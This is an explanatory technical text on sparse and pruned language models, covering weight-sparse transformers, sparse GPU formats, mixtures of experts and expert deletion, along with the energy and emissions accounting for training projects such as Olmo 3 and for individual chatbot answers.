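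NQ-Open comes closer to a test of stored facts. At 70% sparsity, Qwen3-8B lost 44% of its correct answers on NQ-Open, even though BEST had trained it on 524 million tokens during and after the deletions. This supports the view that removable weights store knowledge. But Jang and colleagues did not sort the questions by how often their answers appear in the training text, so the result does not separate rare facts from common ones. Accuracy fell even further on GSM8K, which tests grade-school arithmetic rather than rare knowledge.

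Comparing a pruned model with a smaller one is a more direct test of waste. Deleting half the weights of LLaMA-2-13B with one-shot Wanda pruning raised its perplexity from 4.57 to 5.56. That is worse than the 5.12 of the unpruned LLaMA-2-7B, which has about as many weights as remained. The pruned model still scored about a point higher than the 7B model on the seven multiple-choice tests. The deleted weights had helped to predict ordinary text, but removing them barely affected scores on those tests.

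## Networks built to use few weights: a sparse language model and mixtures of experts

Pruning a finished model saves none of the energy used to train it. Engineers can also design a network to use few of its possible weights from early in training, as they have with two kinds of language model. A weight-sparse transformer has large tables of weights in which nearly every entry is zero. A mixture of experts has full tables but uses only a few of them for each token. On current hardware, the weight-sparse transformer takes far more computation than an ordinary model of the same quality, while the mixture of experts takes far less than an ordinary model with the same number of weights.

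### A language model with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI built weight-sparse transformers to make language models easier to understand, not to save energy. Each unit in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, which makes it hard to trace how the network reaches an answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so each unit kept only a few connections.

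Training starts with a dense network. After every step, the software keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps shrinks steadily and reaches its final value halfway through training, or 80% of the way through for the largest, sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because the software still computes its gradient and Adam still keeps its running averages. If its update is large enough, it replaces one of the weights that had been kept.

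In the two-weight model, this rule changes the solution that training finds. One step of gradient descent from (0, 0) takes the weights to (0.5, 1). Keeping only the larger weight gives (0, 1), and the output is 2. The next step gives (0.3, 1.6), which the rule changes to (0, 1.6). With further steps, the weights converge to (0, 2.5), a sparse solution that plain gradient descent does not reach.

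Gao and colleagues found that, among models of the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights were worse at predicting Python code, their measure of capability. But enlarging the weight tables while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed lowered the loss, because a larger table offers more places to put the same number of weights. If one position in 1,000 is occupied, it takes about 11 bits to specify where each nonzero weight sits, so the pattern of connections can itself hold a lot of information.

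In return, the models became easier to understand. For each of 20 small tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of a model that could do the task alone. In sparse models, this part had about a sixteenth as many connections as the equivalent part of a dense model with a similar loss. Nine connections were enough to choose the right closing quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Ordinary GPU code processes every entry in a table of weights, even when only one in 1,000 is nonzero. Many units also stop activating during training. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an article for general readers, describes dense models as fundamentally more efficient to deploy and proposes extracting sparse circuits from them as one way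 to avoid this inefficiency.

Later work has reduced the loss of capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a model with a sparse core and a dense output layer recovers more capability than a fully sparse one. According to the November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, weight-sparse training still needs substantially more computation than ordinary training, and researchers struggle to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

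### Why a zero still costs energy

GPUs are fast because they process numbers in blocks. The processor copies a rectangular block of weights from main memory, and special circuits called tensor cores multiply the whole block at once. A zero scattered among other weights is copied and multiplied with the rest of its block, so it takes as much memory access and computation as any other weight.

A GPU can skip scattered zeros on its general-purpose cores, which can handle each weight separately but are much slower than its tensor cores. According to figures cited by Gao and colleagues, the tensor cores of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, can do about 989 trillion low-precision operations a second, and all its other circuits together about 60 trillion. Skipping zeros could therefore be faster only if fewer than 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, they found that the general-purpose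 cores were faster only when less than 1% were.

Gao and colleagues doubt that better chips would close the gap. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring that can bring any weight to any multiplier, and this wiring takes up space that a chip for dense blocks can use for more multipliers.

Sparse weights help more when a model's speed is limited by reading memory rather than by arithmetic. When a model generates text for one user, it reads every weight from main memory for each token and uses each weight only once per reading. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, calculate that Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, can do 80 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, while this work needs only about one operation per byte. The processor therefore has time to work out where the nonzero weights belong, and reading less data makes it faster.

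But the positions of the nonzero weights also take up memory. A common format stores a 16-bit column number next to each 16-bit weight, so a table with half its weights removed takes as much memory as the full table. Macko and Boža's format instead stores the distance from one nonzero weight to the next in only 4 bits. For nonzero weights in columns 3, 10 and 30, the distances are 3, 7 and 20. Four bits can express distances only up to 16, so the format stores an extra zero in column 26 and splits the 20 into 16 and 4. Each nonzero weight then takes about 20 bits instead of 32. With half its weights removed, the table shrinks to 0.5 × 20/16 = 62.5% of its full size. The format starts to save memory when slightly more than 20% of the weights are removed.

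Macko and Boža tested the format on LLaMA-2-7B, which they pruned with Wanda and ran on an RTX 4090. Without skipping zeros, the model takes 13.59 gigabytes and produces about 66.5 tokens a second at any sparsity.

| Sparsity | Memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.77 GB | 66.4 |
| 30% | 12.08 GB | 73.9 |
| 50% | 8.87 GB | 98.6 |
| 70% | 5.61 GB | 150.8 |
| 90% | 2.67 GB | 255.0 |

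For a single user on a consumer GPU, skipping zeros therefore starts to speed up the model between 20% and 30% sparsity. The gains at 70% and above are of little use with Wanda, because pruning that much with this method damages the model too severely. At 50%, where the damage is moderate, the model runs about 1.5 times as fast.

Data centres usually process several users' requests together, so one reading of the weights serves many tokens, which leaves less spare arithmetic capacity for decoding the positions of the nonzero weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that at about 50% sparsity, all earlier software for sparse tables ran slower than dense multiplication on modern data-centre GPUs. Their own software is faster than dense multiplication on an H100 for groups of 16 or 32 requests. It is still slower when a model reads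 a long prompt, because the GPU then processes hundreds of tokens at once and arithmetic limits the speed.

### Two nonzeros in every four

The tensor cores of recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode that skips zeros, but it works only for tables in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, known as the 2:4 pattern. The GPU stores only two weights from each group of four, with 2 bits each for their position, and can work up to twice as fast. Gao and colleagues tried this mode and usually gained less than the theoretical factor of two.

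The 2:4 pattern also forces pruning to delete some weights that are more important than ones it keeps. Suppose a method removes the least important half of the weights, and these are scattered at random. A group of four then has exactly two weights left in only 6 cases out of 16. In 5 cases out of 16 it has three or four left, so pruning to the 2:4 pattern has to delete the surplus and keep less important weights elsewhere. Lu and colleagues compare the resulting perplexities on Wikipedia text for a 7-billion-weight Llama model pruned with Wanda and with RIA, a more recent one-shot method.

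| Pruning at 50% sparsity | Wanda | RIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Zeros anywhere | 7.79 | 6.88 |
| Two zeros in every four | 11.6 | 11.3 |

With either method, the fixed pattern more than doubled the perplexity, while placing the zeros freely raised it by 26% to 42%. Lu and colleagues try to use the fast mode without this increase in perplexity. Their software stores as many nonzero weights as it can in the 2:4 pattern and puts the rest, about 18%, into empty slots in other groups. The general-purpose cores then move those weights back to their proper places just before the multiplication.

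Other engineers reduce only the memory traffic. *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes software called Flash-LLM, which reads the weights in compressed form, fills the zeros back in on the chip, and multiplies the full blocks as usual. The paper also describes a design for a modified tensor core that could handle scattered zeros directly.

Faster execution usually saves energy too, but Badour and colleagues measured energy use and found that the saving can be much smaller than the share of weights removed.

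### Staying sparse during training

Skipping zero weights is harder in training than in use. In the sparsest OpenAI models, the general-purpose cores would do a thousandth as many multiplications as the tensor cores at a sixteenth of the speed, so in theory they could finish multiplying by the weights about 60 times faster. But training also needs the gradients, and a zero weight can have a nonzero gradient. Computing the gradients for a whole table of weights therefore takes as much work as in a dense network. Gao and colleagues need only the gradients of the weights that survive each step, but they do not know which weights will survive until they have computed all the gradients.

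DropBack, a 2018 method that Golub, Lemieux and Lis (2019) describe in *Full deep neural network training on a pruned weight budget*, lets training change only a fixed number of weights, those with the largest accumulated gradients. All the others keep their random starting values. The processor doesn't need to store those values, because a random number generator can reproduce each one from the weight's index. Golub and colleagues estimate that regenerating a value uses less than 1/400 of the energy of reading one from main memory.

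A digit classifier with 267,000 weights had an error of 1.41% when all of them could change during training, 1.51% when 50,000 could, and 2.58% when only 5,000 could. On ImageNet, an 18-layer residual network lost no accuracy when only about a twelfth of its weights could change. On handwritten digits, Golub and colleagues could cut the number of weights that changed 60-fold if they kept the rest at their starting values, but only twofold if they set the rest to zero. This is consistent with the lottery ticket experiments, where small networks often needed their original starting weights.

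A network trained with DropBack has almost no zero weights, although most of its weights are untrained. The untrained weights still take part in the arithmetic, so the savings come from fewer memory reads. Golub and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary GPU and based their case for energy savings on published figures for memory access.

Dynamic sparse training uses real zeros, and the network stays equally sparse throughout training. At regular intervals, the software deletes some active weights, usually the smallest, and activates the same number elsewhere. If it chooses the new positions at random, it needs no gradients for the zero weights, which in principle removes the obstacle that Gao and colleagues faced.

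Two papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, apply this to language models. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that the loss jumped each time the software activated new weights, and traced the jumps to Adam. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A new weight has no history, so after its first gradient g the averages are only 0.1 × g and 0.001 × g². The weight then moves by

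0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2 times the learning rate,

whereas an established weight usually moves by less than the learning rate itself, since its gradients partly cancel over time.

Xiao and colleagues correct the averages according to the age of each weight and raise a new weight's learning rate gradually over ten steps. They also use a higher learning rate for sparser networks. The table shows perplexity on web text for a model with 350 million weight positions, trained on 2.6 billion tokens.

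| Density | Zeros never move | Zeros move, ordinary Adam | Zeros move, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 24.71 | 21.61 |
| 30% | 23.55 | 26.38 | 22.93 |
| 20% | 25.40 | 27.87 | 23.93 |
| 10% | 27.44 | 28.96 | 25.85 |

Moving the connections gave worse results than leaving them in place before the correction, but better results at every density after it. The performance gap between sparse and dense models also narrowed as the models grew. In a longer run with a billion weight positions, perplexity was 15.61 with the new method and 15.56 with ordinary dense training.

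The measured benefit in training is lower memory use. Ordinary training with Adam stores four numbers for each weight: its value, its gradient and the two averages. For a billion weights in 16 bits, these take 8 gigabytes, including 6 for the gradients and averages. If the software stores gradients and averages only for active weights, a network with 40% density needs about 2.4 gigabytes for them, plus a little for recording the weights' positions. Xiao and colleagues measured a model of this size and density and confirmed that both the gradients and the averages take less memory. The activities, which also take a lot of memory during training, do not shrink.

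They do not report faster training or lower energy use, and they write that training speedups still depend on better hardware and software. When the software deleted weights in blocks of 64, which suits GPUs better than scattered zeros, the finished model ran about 1.3 times as fast as the dense one at 70% sparsity and 1.6 times as fast at 95%. If speed had risen in proportion to the drop in nonzero weights, the model would have run 20 times as fast at 95%. Deleting weights in blocks also lowers quality somewhat. At 10% density, blocks of 32 raised perplexity by about one point.

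Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, report a much larger saving, but in counted operations. They trained 500 language models of different sizes and sparsities on limited text, repeated up to 16 times, and fitted a formula to the results. For 1.3 billion tokens of unique text, the formula puts the best dense model at 2.6 billion weights. A model with about 60% sparsity and 0.68 billion nonzero weights matches it with an eighth of the operations. With more text, the saving grows to about tenfold.

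The count includes only operations on nonzero weights. A GPU that also multiplied the zeros would do 2.5 times as many operations at 60% sparsity, which reduces the eightfold saving to about threefold. The comparison also favours sparsity because the dense model is the one with the lowest possible loss, and one with slightly higher loss would need much less computation. The dense model also has 2.6 billion weights for only 1.3 billion training tokens, whereas today's large language models have many tokens per weight.

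The eightfold saving is compatible with Gao and colleagues' estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation, because the two groups measured different things. Wu and colleagues studied moderate sparsity and counted only useful operations, while Gao and colleagues used extreme sparsity and counted all the computation their GPUs did. Both groups agree that, for a fixed number of nonzero weights, spreading them over a larger table improves the model. Wu and colleagues found that this gain levels off or reverses at very high sparsity when training text is limited.

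### How a mixture of experts skips whole tables

A mixture of experts avoids scattered zeros by skipping whole blocks of weights. It replaces the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, where each token passes through one large set of weight tables, with many smaller sets called experts. A small extra table, the router, determines which experts process each token. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty, 2026) sets out the usual calculation.

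For example, suppose a layer has four experts and the router gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into shares of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. If the layer uses two experts per token, it keeps the top two and rescales their shares to add up to 100%. The output is then

0.73 × (output of expert 1) + 0.27 × (output of expert 2).

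The layer does not compute the outputs of experts 3 and 4 for this token. The router may choose a different pair for the next token, and every layer has its own router and experts.

The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token, about 3%. If each active weight takes one multiplication, a token needs 49 billion multiplications. A dense model with as many weights would need 1.6 trillion, about 33 times more. GPUs can skip the unused multiplications because each chosen expert is a full block of nonzero weights, which suits their tensor cores.

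Memory use doesn't shrink in the same way. The router's choice of experts isn't known in advance, so all of them have to be kept in memory. At 16 bits each, 1.6 trillion weights take 3.2 terabytes, which would fill 40 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, while the 49 billion active weights would fit on two.

Processing many tokens together doesn't solve this. Suppose a router spreads its choices evenly and picks 8 of 128 experts for each token. The chance that none of 100 tokens uses a given expert is (120/128)^100, or about 0.16%, so the GPUs need practically every expert for every group of tokens. A dense layer that does the same amount of arithmetic per token has as many weights as 8 experts, and the GPUs read them once for all 100 tokens. For the mixture, they read nearly all 128 experts, or about 16 times as much. Since reading a weight from main memory takes much more energy than multiplying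 by it, a mixture of experts may save less energy than you would expect from its operation count.

Training a mixture of experts is also an exception to the rule that each training example changes nearly every weight. An expert that the router does not choose for a token has no effect on the output, so its weights get no gradient from that token. Over a training run, though, the router sends tokens to nearly every expert, and their weights end up nonzero like those of a dense network.

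### Deleting whole experts

Goel and colleagues tested whether deleting experts damages a mixture of experts in proportion to the number deleted, as it would if the model had no more weights than it needed. They used two open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which has 128. Their method, MAESTRO, has a model write text from 250 sample passages and counts how often a token that used one expert goes on to use each expert in the next layer. From these counts, it calculates the share of visits each expert would get in the long run, then deletes the experts with the smallest shares, the same number from each layer.

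After the deletion, the researchers briefly trained a small set of correction weights in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and left the experts and routers unchanged. The table shows the average score on 17 tests as a share of the original model's, with results for random deletion and for a method that merges similar experts.

| Model | Experts removed | MAESTRO | Random deletion | Merging |
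|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25% | 98.9% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50% | 92.6% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 25% | 99.4% | 91.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50% | 93.4% | 78.8% | 74.6% |

Even deleting a quarter of the experts at random lowered the average score by less than a tenth, so this design clearly still has redundancy. The experts do not seem to be copies of one another, though, since merging similar ones gave worse results than deleting experts at random. Goel and colleagues cite another explanation for merging's worse results, which is that it takes away some of the router's control over which expert handles which token.

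These averages make the models look better than they are. Some of the retained performance comes from the extra training. Qwen3-30B's perplexity fell from 7.2 to 6.4 after it lost a quarter of its experts, an improvement that deletion alone is unlikely to cause. Most of the tests are also multiple-choice, a format that hid much of the damage from pruning in dense models too.

The losses also differed by subject. When Qwen3-30B lost half its experts, its score on general language tests fell only from 76.7% to 75.7%, but its score on science and medical questions fell from 63.3% to 52.1%. The rarely used experts seem to hold some specialized knowledge, and a model without them can score almost as well as before on tests that don't require that knowledge.

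Deleting experts saves memory but little arithmetic. As long as each layer keeps more experts than it uses per token, the router still selects the same number, so each token takes about as many multiplications as before. The weights fit on fewer GPUs, and the GPUs read fewer weights for each batch of tokens.

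## What building a model costs: the energy account of Olmo 3

The electricity a smaller network could save depends partly on the share of a project's electricity that goes into training that network. Most published estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the electricity used by the whole Olmo 3 project, including experiments and failed runs. Morrison works at the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that develops the Olmo models.

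### From GPU power to emissions

Morrison and colleagues logged the power draw of the GPUs more than once a second and converted it into data-centre energy and then into emissions:

data-centre energy = GPU energy × 1.74 × 1.2

emissions = data-centre energy × 0.332 kg CO2e per kilowatt-hour

The factor 1.74 accounts for the rest of the computing equipment, such as ordinary processors and network switches. The factor 1.2 mainly accounts for cooling. It is the data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. The last number is the carbon intensity of the electricity, which comes from the utility in Austin, Texas. CO2e expresses all greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

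The base model with 32 billion weights, from which both released variants of that size start, took 1,120,912 GPU-hours. Its GPUs drew about 647 watts on average, so they used about 725,400 kilowatt-hours. Then

725,400 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 1,514,671 kilowatt-hours, and

1,514,671 × 0.332 = 502,871 kg, or about 503 tonnes of CO2e.

The factor 1.74 is the least certain number. The research group Epoch AI derived it from the specifications of a newer Nvidia system at peak operation, whereas Olmo 3 trained on H100 servers. Leaving it out would lower the electricity figures by 43%. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports metered electricity from a French supercomputer that works out at 0.90 kilowatt-hours per H100 hour, including storage and cooling. The formula gives 1.35 for Olmo 3's larger base model. The factor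 could therefore be too high, but the French GPUs served many projects and may have run at lower load, so the comparison does not settle it.

### Where the electricity went

The whole project used about 12.3 gigawatt-hours and emitted about 4,251 tonnes of CO2e, roughly the emissions from supplying 847 US homes with electricity for a year.

| Part of the project | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
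| Final training runs | 1.9 GWh | 647 t |
| Development runs | 8.3 GWh | 2,757 t |
| Generating training text | 2.0 GWh | 675 t |
| Manufacturing the hardware | not counted | 172 t |
| Total | 12.3 GWh | 4,251 t |

The figure for generated text is rougher than the others because the text was generated on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee, but the 675 tonnes match a calculation that uses the overhead and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre.

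Development runs are the experiments, comparisons and failures that come before a final run. They took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, not counting text generation. The share varies by stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share spent on development |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on general text | 4.07 million | 68.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and tests of data mixtures | 2.48 million | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.30 million | 92.9% |
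| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.07 million | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 91.8% |

Each stage has its own settings and data to test, so a longer pipeline needs more experiments. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reported that the previous Olmo models used 459 megawatt-hours for development and 913 for final training runs. The 2026 paper gives the development share as about 50%, but that is the ratio of development to final training. Development used about a third of the combined energy.

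The final run took a larger share in at least one earlier project: *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open model with 176 billion weights, attributes about 37% of the project's computing emissions to it. Olmo 3's 82% for development fits what companies spend. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The energy shares may differ from these spending shares because experiments tend to use GPUs less fully than final runs do.

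### Why the reasoning variant took 17 times more

Each Olmo 3 size comes in an instruction variant, which answers directly, and a reasoning variant. At 32 billion weights, the training specific to the reasoning variant used 98,464 kilowatt-hours, about 17 times the 5,659 used for the instruction variant.

Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to problems, software checks the answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Writing them used 87% of the energy in its separate training, and the GPUs that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for new answers.

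Generating each token also took a lot of energy. If the model generated about as many tokens as the weight updates used, 18.7 billion, each took about 16 joules. Pretraining took just under one joule per token, even though it also needs a backward pass. Generation probably uses more energy because it has to read the weights again for every new token in an answer, while pretraining reads them once for many tokens.

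Even so, counting only final runs, the reasoning variant's separate training used 6.5% as much energy as the base model's training. The 17-fold ratio compares two small parts of the project.

### What fewer weights would save

Pretraining energy grew almost in proportion to the number of weights. The larger Olmo 3 model has 4.6 times as many weights as the smaller one, and pretraining it on about the same amount of text took 4.7 times as much energy. Pretraining used a little under 30 picojoules per weight per token. Training needs roughly three multiplications and three additions per weight per token, which together take about 3 picojoules on an H100 by the earlier figures. The other nine tenths of the energy goes to moving data, running the rest of the servers, and cooling.

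Weights that the model stores but does not use for a token add very little to the training energy. The 2025 account by Morrison and colleagues includes a mixture-of-experts model that stores 7 billion weights but uses 1 billion per token. Training it took 10.8 megawatt-hours per trillion tokens, compared with 10 for a dense model with 1 billion weights and 39 for a dense model with 7 billion.

If half of Olmo 3's weights were redundant, and leaving them out from the start halved the energy of every final run, the project would save about 1 gigawatt-hour, or 8% of its electricity. If the energy of the development runs also halved, the saving would be 42%. Both figures overstate the likely saving, because pruning half the weights of a language model usually lowers its quality somewhat, and GPUs save little energy when the missing weights are scattered.

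The effect of a smaller network on the energy used for experiments depends on the size of the networks in those experiments. Pretraining experiments can use small stand-ins, but the later stages, which account for 59% of Olmo 3's development hours, start from an already pretrained model. In the earlier Olmo project, about 70% of the development energy went to models of 7 and 13 billion weights, the largest sizes it trained. Much of the experimental work would therefore probably take less energy with a smaller network. The energy for generating training text might not change, because it depends on the models that write the text.

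Sparse training adds settings of its own, such as how many weights to keep and how often to move the connections, and testing these could reduce the saving. If each run uses less energy, developers may also do more runs, which would reduce the saving further. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn of such a rebound in open-source AI, although they acknowledge that nobody has firmly established that efficiency gains cause the growth in its energy use.

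### The 626,000-pound estimate

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) did much to shape public discussion of training energy. Its best-known figure, 626,155 pounds of CO2e (284 tonnes), is about five times what an average car emits over its lifetime, including fuel. That figure is an estimate for an architecture search, in which software trains many candidate networks to find a better design. Training one large translation model of the time produced only 192 pounds.

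The search, run by Google researchers, took 979 million training steps. A full-size translation model took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight GPUs, so Strubell and colleagues calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on the same hardware. They multiplied this by the 1,515 watts drawn by the GPUs and server and by an average PUE of 1.58 to get 656,347 kilowatt-hours. They then calculated the emissions using the US average of 0.954 pounds per kilowatt-hour.

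But the search had used a much smaller stand-in task, so each step used far less energy. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the details. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), they calculated that the search used 7.5 megawatt-hours and emitted 3.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The earlier estimate was 88 times too high. The misunderstanding about the task accounts for a factor of 18.7, and Google's more efficient chips and data centre account for the remaining 4.7.

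Experiments can also prevent more emissions than they cause. The search found a network with 37% fewer weights that was as accurate as the standard one and took 25% less energy to train. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using this design in one later chatbot, Meena, avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced.

Another finding from 2019 has held up better. Strubell and colleagues counted 4,789 training jobs in the logs of one of their own language projects. Developing the model took about 240,000 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times the 120 GPU-hours needed to train it once.

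### Why the grid can matter more than the weights

GPT-3 and BLOOM have almost the same number of weights, 175 and 176 billion, but Patterson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3's final training run emitted 552 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while BLOOM's team reports 25 tonnes. GPT-3 used about three times as much electricity, 1,287 megawatt-hours against 433. The rest of the 22-fold gap comes from the carbon intensity of the grid. Patterson and colleagues assumed the US average of 0.429 kg per kilowatt-hour for GPT-3, while BLOOM's team trained in France, where nuclear power keeps the figure near 0.057.

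The grid can even change which of two models has the higher emissions. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's report on its first LLaMA models, gives 27 tonnes for BLOOM and 82 for Meta's OPT-175B on the grids that supplied them. At the US average of 0.385 kg per kilowatt-hour, BLOOM would have emitted about 182 tonnes and OPT about 137.

Building Olmo 3's larger base model in Texas caused 503 tonnes of emissions. At France's 2024 emission rate of 0.0217 kg per kilowatt-hour, the same electricity would have caused about 33 tonnes. To reduce emissions that far in Texas by shrinking the network, the developers would have had to cut it from 32 billion weights to about 2 billion.

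Even within one country, Patterson and colleagues found five- to tenfold differences in emissions per kilowatt-hour between data centres of the same company. Google's data centre in Iowa drew on a grid that emitted 0.478 kg per kilowatt-hour, but the figure fell to 0.080 once they subtracted the clean electricity that Google bought on the same grid in the same hour. Some reviewers objected that moving work to a clean data centre only pushes other work to dirtier ones. Patterson and colleagues replied that data centres often have idle capacity and that buying clean power pays for new wind and solar plants. That reply is weaker when computing capacity is scarce. A cleaner grid does not reduce the amount of electricity used, whereas removing weights can.

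Lucie 7B, an open French model, shows how much the comparison depends on what each account includes. Léobet and colleagues report 21.1 tonnes of emissions for its pretraining, including a share from manufacturing the GPUs, storage, power supply and cooling system. They leave out the building itself, the staff and any later use of the model. Manufacturing makes up nearly half the total, compared with 4% for Olmo 3, mainly because French electricity is so clean.

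The smaller Olmo 3 base model, like Lucie, has 7 billion weights and was trained on H100s. Its training took 246,513 GPU-hours and emitted 105 tonnes. Lucie's training emitted a fifth as much but took 574,564 GPU-hours, although it processed fewer than half as many tokens. Models with the same number of weights, trained on the same kind of GPU, therefore need not use similar amounts of energy. Léobet and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about efficiency from such comparisons.

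| Project | What the figures include | Electricity | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Final run | 1,287 MWh | 552 t |
| BLOOM | Final run | 433 MWh | 25 t |
| Earlier Olmo models | Final and development runs (GPUs and cooling only), hardware manufacturing | 1,372 MWh | 493 t |
| Lucie 7B | Pretraining, storage, cooling, hardware manufacturing | about 520 MWh | 21 t |
| Olmo 3 | Final and development runs, generated text, hardware manufacturing | 12,300 MWh | 4,251 t |

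*A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader account that includes data storage, laptops and international flights for a set of Arabic models with up to 13 billion weights. Activities other than training the main models used about 30% of the project's 59 megawatt-hours.

In *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025) estimated the energy use of models from the preceding decade and found exponential growth, even after accounting for cleaner grids and more efficient hardware. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) had forecast a decline in emissions after a plateau.

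### What the leading developers publish

Morrison and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that, to their knowledge, nobody had published the energy use of each later training stage. If so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, had published no comparable account. OpenAI has not disclosed how much electricity GPT-4's training took, and Raza and colleagues estimate its emissions at anywhere from 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes. Google released figures for several language models in 2021, but gave only one combined emissions figure for the pretraining of its open Gemma models.

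Meta has reported more than most large companies. It put emissions from training Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights, at 8,930 tonnes, about twice Olmo 3's total for the whole project. Meta calculated its Llama 3 figures as if the GPUs always drew their maximum power, which overstates their use, and left out development runs, which understates the project's total. If development took the same share as it did for Olmo 3, the omission would be much larger than the overstatement, but Meta has not published the data to check. The corporate sustainability rules that Raza and colleagues reviewed do not require emissions figures for individual models.

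## What one chatbot answer costs, and how much of it redundant weights explain

Google has published more about the energy of answering prompts than about the energy of building its models. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. A 100-watt television uses that much in about nine seconds. The total has four parts:

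| Part | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators (GPUs and Google's own TPU chips) | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines that stand ready for surges in demand | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

Google measured energy use at the power supplies of the machines that serve Gemini, over at least a day, and divided it by the number of prompts. The figure excludes the energy used by training, the internet connection and the user's device.

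The 0.24 watt-hours is the average energy per prompt for one Gemini model. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models by this average and used the model that answered the middle prompt in the ranking, so the figure is not quite the energy of the middle prompt itself. Prompts that go to a larger model can use far more. Outsiders can't convert the figure into energy per weight because the researchers did not publish which model it was, how many weights it uses for each token, or how long its answers are.

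### From a short answer to a coding agent

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimated the energy of an answer without access to a company's meters. They work at Microsoft, and the journal *Joule* published the study in 2026. Their estimate rests on a simple formula:

energy per answer = PUE × server power × tokens in the answer / tokens per second

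For example, a server with eight H100 GPUs that draws 7.1 kilowatts and produces 2,000 tokens a second uses about 3.6 joules per token. A 300-token answer uses 0.30 watt-hours, or 0.36 with a PUE of 1.2.

Oviedo and colleagues repeated this calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE, using three open models with more than 200 billion weights. The median result was 0.31 watt-hours per answer, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60. For the long answers that reasoning models write, which had a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 watt-hours.

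Bahi began collecting published energy estimates for *TokWatt* (2026) in October 2026. The database now holds 134 estimates from 13 sources. Some count only the accelerators and others count whole servers, so Bahi multiplies each accelerator-only figure by 1.72, the ratio of 0.24 to 0.14 in Google's measurement, and adjusts others for cooling.

| Task | Typical energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh |
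| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh |

The evidence is weaker for the lower rows of the table. Five estimates from different groups for the standard models of large chatbots all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. The typical value for a short answer matches the figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2025 without explaining the method. Nine of the ten estimates for reasoning answers come from a single study.

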